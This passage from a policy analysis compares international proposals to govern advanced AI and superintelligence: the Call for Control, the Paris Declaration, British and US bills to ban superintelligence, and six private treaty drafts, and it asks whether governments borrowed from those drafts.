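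The institution is the part most similar to the private drafts. It would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". All six drafts provide for institutions or leave room for them, but the drafts would attach heavier consequences to crossing a threshold.

| Proposal | Institution | What follows when an AI project passes a threshold |
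|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | A body that UN members would explore creating | States meet |
| Compute cap treaty | An agency, left to later negotiation | Governments must regulate the system, or ban it above a higher limit |
| TAISC | A commission and a joint laboratory | Only the joint laboratory may train the model, and nobody may above a higher limit |
| Framework convention outline | A conference of the parties, with other bodies to follow | Limits depend on the system's level of risk, once states have agreed a protocol |
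| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A network of national safety institutes | Audits, then a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| MIRI's two drafts | An international council and technical body or agency | Inspectors must approve the training run, or the state must ban it above a higher limit |

Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into well-defended networks without human help. Under the leaders' proposal, the institution would invite governments to a meeting, and the company could keep selling the model while they talked. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a finding of unacceptable risk would pause development. Under MIRI's longer draft, the company would have needed permission before training the model.

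If passing a threshold triggers only a meeting, it matters less that a model's capabilities are hard to predict before training. A false alarm would waste a few days of diplomats' time, whereas under a ban it could halt a harmless project. The leaders could therefore accept a vaguer threshold than the treaty drafters can.

"Enable verification" could describe an inspectorate like the one MIRI proposes, or an office that helps national institutes compare their tests. The phrase is too general to show that the leaders borrowed from any draft.

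The leaders did not propose a ban on superintelligence or any other AI system, and they set no cap on computing power. They accepted no legal duty, not even to negotiate, and a government could meet the third request by commissioning a study. Still, they went further than the UN advisory body that declined to recommend a new agency in 2024. Twenty governments were now willing to consider an institution with a role in verification, and several, including Kenya and South Africa, are outside the group of rich countries that dominated earlier AI initiatives.

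### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. Five of the governments, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, had also been among the first signatories of the Call for Control. The other four were Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments are not among the signatories.

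The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format so that people could compare them. Companies promised to follow safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

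The Paris commitments are closest to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which also relies on national bodies and outside checks. But the signatories did not agree that work on a model with unacceptable risks must stop. In a country that has set no standards, a company could keep its promise without changing anything. Developers also agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices, so a company could argue that it already does enough.

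The companies made one unusually concrete commitment, which was to have mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. Limiting this to models they control is sensible, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. But the companies kept the power to order a shutdown, which MIRI's longer draft might give to an international council, and they accepted no rule about when to use it.

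The declaration lists the Call for Control among the efforts it builds on, so the Call reached the "cited by name" level within seven weeks. The Paris signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help with reporting incidents, which falls short of the institution the Call proposed.

The declaration is soft law, with no ratification clause or procedure for disputes. Even so, the companies' signatures are useful. A treaty among these nine governments would not bind the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, so the companies' promises may affect more frontier AI than a treaty with the same wording would. But a company can drop its promise at any time, and the other signatories could do little more than object.

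### The European Union and Canada

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed the Call for Control, as did leaders from eight of the EU's 27 member states. By signing, she supported exploring an institution but did not endorse any treaty draft. The Commission would need authorisation from the member governments to open treaty negotiations for the EU. The EU did not sign the Paris Declaration, although Finland, France and the Netherlands did.

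An international institution that set standards would fit well with the EU's AI Act. MIRI's agreement would be a much bigger change, since the Act only adds duties for training runs above a certain size, while the agreement would ban runs a tenth of that size.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed the Call, and Canada joined the Paris Declaration. The government has therefore supported exploring an institution and working on common evaluations, but neither text commits Canada to banning superintelligence.

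### What British ministers have told Parliament

British ministers have faced repeated calls for an international agreement on superintelligence. Replying for the government in the Lords on 8 January 2026, Lord Leong said there was considerable debate about when such systems might arrive (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

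Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that states can agree in difficult times. He also recalled Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. This is a good example of a rule made before the technology existed, but Britain did not need any other country's consent to make it. Lord Clement-Jones preferred the Montreal Protocol and said that every country had signed it within two years. States did agree on it quickly, but it took until 2009 for every UN member to ratify it.

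Other peers doubted that a moratorium could work. Lord Tarassenko had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that tests advanced models, and concluded that a moratorium could not be enforced. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term with Trump in the White House. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, said he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence while the West held back.

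Markham criticised a one-sided moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed. But he also argued that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, which, if true, would also count against a treaty. He is probably wrong about today's largest training runs, which need data centres big enough for intelligence services to find. His argument would be much stronger if developers learned to build dangerous systems with a few hundred chips.

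Baroness Lloyd, the minister, did not answer Hunt's question, and she neither accepted nor expressly rejected a moratorium. She described AISI's tests of more than 30 models and its work with institutes abroad, and mentioned the Council of Europe convention as a baseline for shared values.

By September the government had accepted more of the campaigners' reasoning. In a written statement about the summer's incidents, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that the risks were "inherently transnational" and that no country could address them alone (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He thought existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, but warned that AI's capabilities might advance faster than the techniques for controlling it. He offered to work more closely with foreign safety institutes and cyber agencies,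 but did not propose a treaty.

Lord Goldsmith then asked what the government was discussing with other governments about international regulation of superintelligence. Lord Wood replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He pointed to AISI's exchanges of information and to an international network on AI evaluation that Britain chairs, but named no talks about regulation. The network includes the United States, which signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration, so it could help governments agree on how to test a model, though they would still have to decide separately what to do if a model failed the test.

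Britain's domestic policy was also unsettled. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November. He called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

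- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Japan, so the most important governments would be present. But its members work by consensus and normally issue declarations without legal force. Burnham has not said whether the compact would be binding.

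His third guardrail resembles the audits in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. That would let them see more than occasional tests would, though he did not say whether they could stop a project. He said his proposal came from discussions with AISI, AI companies and other leaders, and called the guardrails the start of a conversation.

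### Bills and campaigns by legislators

Individual legislators have gone much further than their governments. On 8 September 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, also co-wrote the compute cap treaty. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

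Section 32 of ControlAI's published version of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* briefly outlines a treaty. Ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban on developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. The agreement should provide for verification and inspections, let other states join later and allow parties to put pressure on those that stay out. Ministers would also have to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months and report to Parliament each year on their attempts to negotiate.

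These contents overlap with MIRI's longer draft, but the bill leaves out the hard questions, such as who would run the treaty and how its members would vote. The bill only requires ministers to seek an agreement, so they could comply by trying and failing, though the annual reports would make it embarrassing not to try.

The bill's definition would need revising before other countries could use it. It covers an AI that could seriously damage British security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This gives British officials a more specific test than MIRI's "destruction of humanity". In a treaty, though, each party might apply the test to its own institutions, and a system able to defeat a small country's police might pose no such threat to the United States.

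ControlAI's bill would require ministers to monitor who receives computing power, but unlike Miotti's earlier treaty, it sets no FLOP cap. Instead, it would make it a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to work on AI that can do much of AI research by itself. Burnham has warned about the danger of such AI, but none of his guardrails would forbid work on it. In the published version of the bill, the penalty for ignoring safety precautions mistakenly refers to section 13(7), which covers ministers' reviews of their own assessments, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence.

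Bills from individual MPs rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support this one, although it was considering narrower measures on national security. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled its next debate on the bill for 13 November.

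Within two weeks of the letter, Burnham gave the campaigners part of what they wanted by saying he hoped to broker a global AI agreement through the G20. The timing is consistent with the campaigners having influenced him, but the prime minister could have had the same idea from AISI or from the summer's incidents. The pressure continued after he spoke. Sobel wrote that he had joined a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who wanted binding rules on the most powerful AI. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate on 26 October to call for an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

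In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill's definition comes closer than any of the government statements to the wording of a private draft. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar write that one part covers AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes it as also covering humanity's destruction. MIRI's drafts refer to an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".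 The summary does not credit MIRI, however, and both could have drawn on the same source.

The other part of the definition is much broader than MIRI's. It covers any AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best models already match people at many tasks, so a court might have to decide whether the bill permanently banned products already on sale.

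The Act contains no treaty articles, but its foreign policy clause would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use alliances and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The summary does not propose an institution, a deadline or an inspection system. Congress can state such a policy, but the president conducts negotiations, and Trump has rejected international control of AI. Cappelletti also thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-majority Congress.

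In Canada, more than 30 lawmakers backed a campaign on superintelligence in June 2026, before the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration. Their support may have made it easier for Carney to sign both, but it does not create a law or commit the government to seek a treaty.

### Where the private drafts stand

The Call, the Paris Declaration and Burnham's guardrails do not mention any of the six private drafts. This does not prove that officials ignored them, because a government can use an idea without naming its author. Scher and colleagues include an appendix of immediate steps that different actors could take towards their agreement, so a government could follow part of the plan without adopting the rest. In the table, "not established" means the evidence does not support any level on the scale, including "ignored".

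| Private draft | Level on the scale | Closest evidence | Can anyone show influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty | Not established | Its co-author founded ControlAI, which wrote the British bill | No. The bill has no FLOP cap, and the government rejected it |
| TAISC | Not established | None of the government statements proposes a joint laboratory | No |
| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | Not established | A panel advising former presidents of the UN General Assembly proposed a similar convention | No. Framework conventions are a common type of treaty, and no government appears to have proposed this one |
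| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Similar without credit, in general ideas only | The Paris signatories rely on national authorities and independent evaluation | No. Many other proposals include both |
| MIRI's tentative draft | Similar without credit, in a legislators' bill only | Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in similar words | No. They may have used another source |
| MIRI's longer draft | Similar without credit, in a legislators' bill only | The same definition | No. Even if they borrowed from MIRI, either draft could be the source |
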